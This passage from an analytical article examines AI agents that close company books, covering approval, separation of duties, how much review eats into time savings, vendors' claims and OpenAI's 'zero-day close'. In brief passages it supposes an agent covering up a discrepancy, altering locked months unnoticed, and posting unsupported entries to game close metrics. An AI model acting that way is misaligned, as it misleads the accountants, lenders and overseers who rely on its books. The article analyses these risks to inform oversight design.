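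Some of the 300 will be in locked months. If the accountant reopens March to correct an error, March's figures will no longer match the report the bank already has. If they correct it in May, May's profit will include a cost that belongs to March. The right choice depends on the amount and on who has relied on the report, so a person should make it. An agent with permission to reopen months could change figures without the knowledge of people who have already used them.

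The same labels would matter if a company's published accounts turned out to be wrong. To tell whether an agent or a bookkeeper caused the misstatement, an investigator would need a record of which entries the agent posted, which it only proposed, and which documents it had read at the time.

### Approval and separation of duties

Companies try not to let one person record a transaction, approve it and reconcile the account, because that person could make a mistake or steal money without anyone else noticing. Accountants call this separation of duties. It is harder to apply when one platform books the transactions, matches them to the bank statement and reviews the result. The statement is still independent evidence, but only about cash, and one vendor's models may all miss the same errors.

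A company could let one agent only draft entries, give another read-only access to reconcile them, and have a person approve the postings. Anthropic's separate templates for a month-end closer and a general ledger reconciler would suit this arrangement. Separate permissions help stop an agent from covering up a discrepancy, but they do less to prevent shared errors, because two agents running on the same model may misread the same invoice in the same way.

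Who approves the agents' drafts also matters. In AI Close, an accountant describes the process the agents follow. If the same accountant approves the drafts, they will tend to confirm that the agents followed the instructions and may miss a mistake in the instructions themselves. A larger firm could have a second accountant approve changes to the instructions. Books Close, a feature Intuit has been testing for accounting firms, could help with this because it offers customized review templates and multiple assignees.

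OpenAI's finance chief gives other companies similar advice in *What building an AI-native finance function taught me* (Friar, 2026). She recommends deciding which data an AI system can access, which actions it can take, when it needs approval and when it should pass a problem to a person. She also says that every output should connect to a reliable source and that only finance staff should be able to authorize changes to an approved baseline. "People own the result," she writes. Puzzle's chief executive, Sasha Orloff, similarly says that AI "cannot automate accountability". Both work for companies that sell AI tools, and this principle is convenient for them because it leaves customers answerable for mistakes.

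Ian Crosby, who co-founded Bench, wants his new company, Synthetic, to take that responsibility. It is building an agent for software businesses that connects to their banking, payroll, billing and email, then asks about anything it can't work out. In BetaKit's *Ian Crosby is back with a new accounting startup*, he compares today's assistive tools to a car that helps the driver steer, where the driver is still at fault in a crash. He wants Synthetic to be more like Waymo's driverless cars, where the company is at fault.

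In May 2026 the system was still making mistakes, and the agents sometimes aced a test on one try and failed it on another. "I don't know if this is possible yet," Crosby said, but he was betting that it would be within 18 to 24 months.

A vendor that had to pay for errors would have a strong reason to measure them, which would be an improvement. After a mistake, though, the customer might still have to correct a tax return or explain new figures to a lender. Compensation also wouldn't undo a decision to hire somebody based on profit that didn't exist.

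### Whether review uses up the saving

An agent may save little time if an accountant has to check every line. The saving depends on how long a check takes compared with making the entry by hand. Suppose a bookkeeper takes one minute to record each of a company's 1,000 monthly transactions, or 16.7 hours in all. An agent records them instead and gets 30 wrong. Checking an entry against its invoice takes the accountant 40 seconds and catches 90% of the errors in the entries checked. Glancing at an entry takes five seconds and catches 30%. Each correction takes three minutes.

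| Review | Errors corrected | Errors left | Accountant's time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every entry against its invoice | 27 | 3 | 12.5 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Glance at every entry | 9 | 21 | 1.8 hours | 14.8 hours |
| Check 150 selected entries against their invoices | 18 | 12 | 2.6 hours | 14.1 hours |

The last row assumes that the 150 entries contain 20 of the 30 errors, because the accountant has chosen entries with unusual suppliers, large amounts or low confidence scores. On these figures, targeted checking takes less than an hour longer than glancing at everything and leaves nine fewer errors. If the selection were no better than chance, the 150 entries would contain only four or five errors, and the accountant would do better to glance at all 1,000.

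The objection therefore holds for full checking, which eliminates most of the saving, but it is less persuasive against review in general. A fair comparison would also include the bookkeeper's own mistakes, which the table leaves out.

Requiring approval for every entry doesn't determine how the accountant reviews them. Puzzle reports that Arlo Financial, an accounting firm, cut the time to close a new client's books from three hours to 30 minutes. If a client had 200 transactions that month and the accountant spent the whole half hour approving them, each would get nine seconds. That is long enough to notice a strange supplier but usually too short to open an invoice. The accountant may have approved routine items in groups and spent the time on the difficult ones. That could be a good way to work, but approving the routine items would then be closer to Intuit's single click than to checking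 each entry.

An audit trail could help show whether someone reviewed an entry before approving it. Puzzle and Kinter both promise a complete trail. It would be more informative if it recorded whether the approver opened the supporting document, as well as the approver's name and the time. A manager who saw 400 approvals in four minutes could then decide whether those entries needed another look.

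Friar suggests counting employee time, review and rework as part of the cost of AI. A model that costs more to run can then cost less overall. If one model costs $5 to run and its work needs three hours of review at $60 an hour, the total is $185. If another costs $40 to run and its work needs two hours of review, the total is $160.

### Time savings that vendors claim

Nearly all of the vendors' impressive figures come from their own customers. Choi and Xie's independent field study found faster closes, but with older software that left more of the work to accountants, so it can't confirm the vendors' claims for these products.

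Puzzle says in its announcement that AI Close is already helping firms triple their client capacity, but it describes one of those firms, Debit & Co., as "on track" to do so. The firm's co-founder reports saving 1 to 1.5 hours per client across 15 clients, or 15 to 22.5 hours in total. That saving alone would triple capacity only if each client had previously taken 1.5 to 2.25 hours. This is possible if the clients are very small businesses and the close is nearly all the firm does for them. Otherwise, the extra capacity would have to come from somewhere else.

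Another Puzzle customer, Accountalent, shortened its close from 15–20 days to 3–5, with the software categorizing 98% of transactions automatically. That 98% includes any transactions the software categorized wrongly.

Kinter claims time savings of "up to 70%" on identifying and managing expenses. The effect on the whole close depends on how much of it that work takes up. If a team spends 40 hours on the close, ten of them on expenses, a 70% saving on expenses shortens the close by seven hours, or 17.5%. Kinter also quotes a customer's controller who says that it identified prepaid expenses her team had missed. This claim is more interesting than the 70% because it is about finding things that weren't in the books, and somebody could verify it by checking the contracts.

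Wesley (2026), which sells a similar product to accounting firms, says the product reduces manual bookkeeping work by more than 90%, but elsewhere in the same announcement it applies that figure to manual review time. Less typing is a clear gain, but a 90% cut in review time could mean that the entries needed less checking or only that people checked them less. Wesley also says that work that took up to two weeks now takes under 24 hours. Some of the two weeks was probably spent waiting for documents, so people's working time may have fallen by much less.

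Pamarco's figure has the same problem. Its agents have automated about 40% of the close tasks across seven legal entities, but tasks vary in length. If a close has 100 tasks, and the 40 automated ones each took five minutes while the other 60 each take half an hour, automation has removed 10% of the working time. The remaining tasks may also be harder to automate. In a PYMNTS Intelligence survey, 90% of finance chiefs named the complexity of connecting their systems as a barrier to going further, up from 67% in 2025.

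A vendor could settle the field study's open questions by testing its claims with randomly chosen starting dates and independent checks on a sample of entries. It would also need to include customers who later left, record the hours people spent on setup, approval and corrections, and count the corrections to months already closed. The cost would be modest for a company with thousands of customers. A small firm could run a rougher test by closing one client's month both with the agent and by hand, then investigating every difference.

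### OpenAI's zero-day close

OpenAI has set itself a more ambitious goal than any of these customers. In what it calls a "zero-day close", the company's leaders would always have a reconciled view of its finances, with each figure traceable to the underlying activity. Friar writes that her team is "still building toward" this, and she does not say how long OpenAI's close takes now.

Most of Friar's examples of tools already in use come from parts of finance other than the close. One drafts answers to investors' questions in seconds, a task that used to take hours, and staff then check the draft. Another, built by a colleague who had never programmed, turns a monthly advertising forecast into weekly and daily plans. For the close, she shows a dashboard that compares the budget with actual spending and includes source checks, accruals and an AI-generated review. Finance staff validate the numbers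 and sign off on them.

Comparing spending with a budget is useful, but a budget doesn't show what the company bought. If a lawyer has done unplanned work and hasn't billed for it, the cost is missing from both the ledger and the budget, so comparing them won't reveal it. Friar's plan also connects purchase orders and transaction details, which would catch the cost if somebody had raised an order for the work. Otherwise, even with a continuous close, the books will omit the cost until the bill arrives.

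Friar proposes judging the close by how long it takes, the share of transactions reconciled automatically, the number of exceptions that need review and the time needed to explain a variance. An agent that posted unsupported entries to make the accounts agree could improve on all four by finishing sooner, matching more transactions, raising fewer exceptions and having an explanation ready for each variance. Friar separately asks whether the result was good enough to use, but none of these measures would show that.
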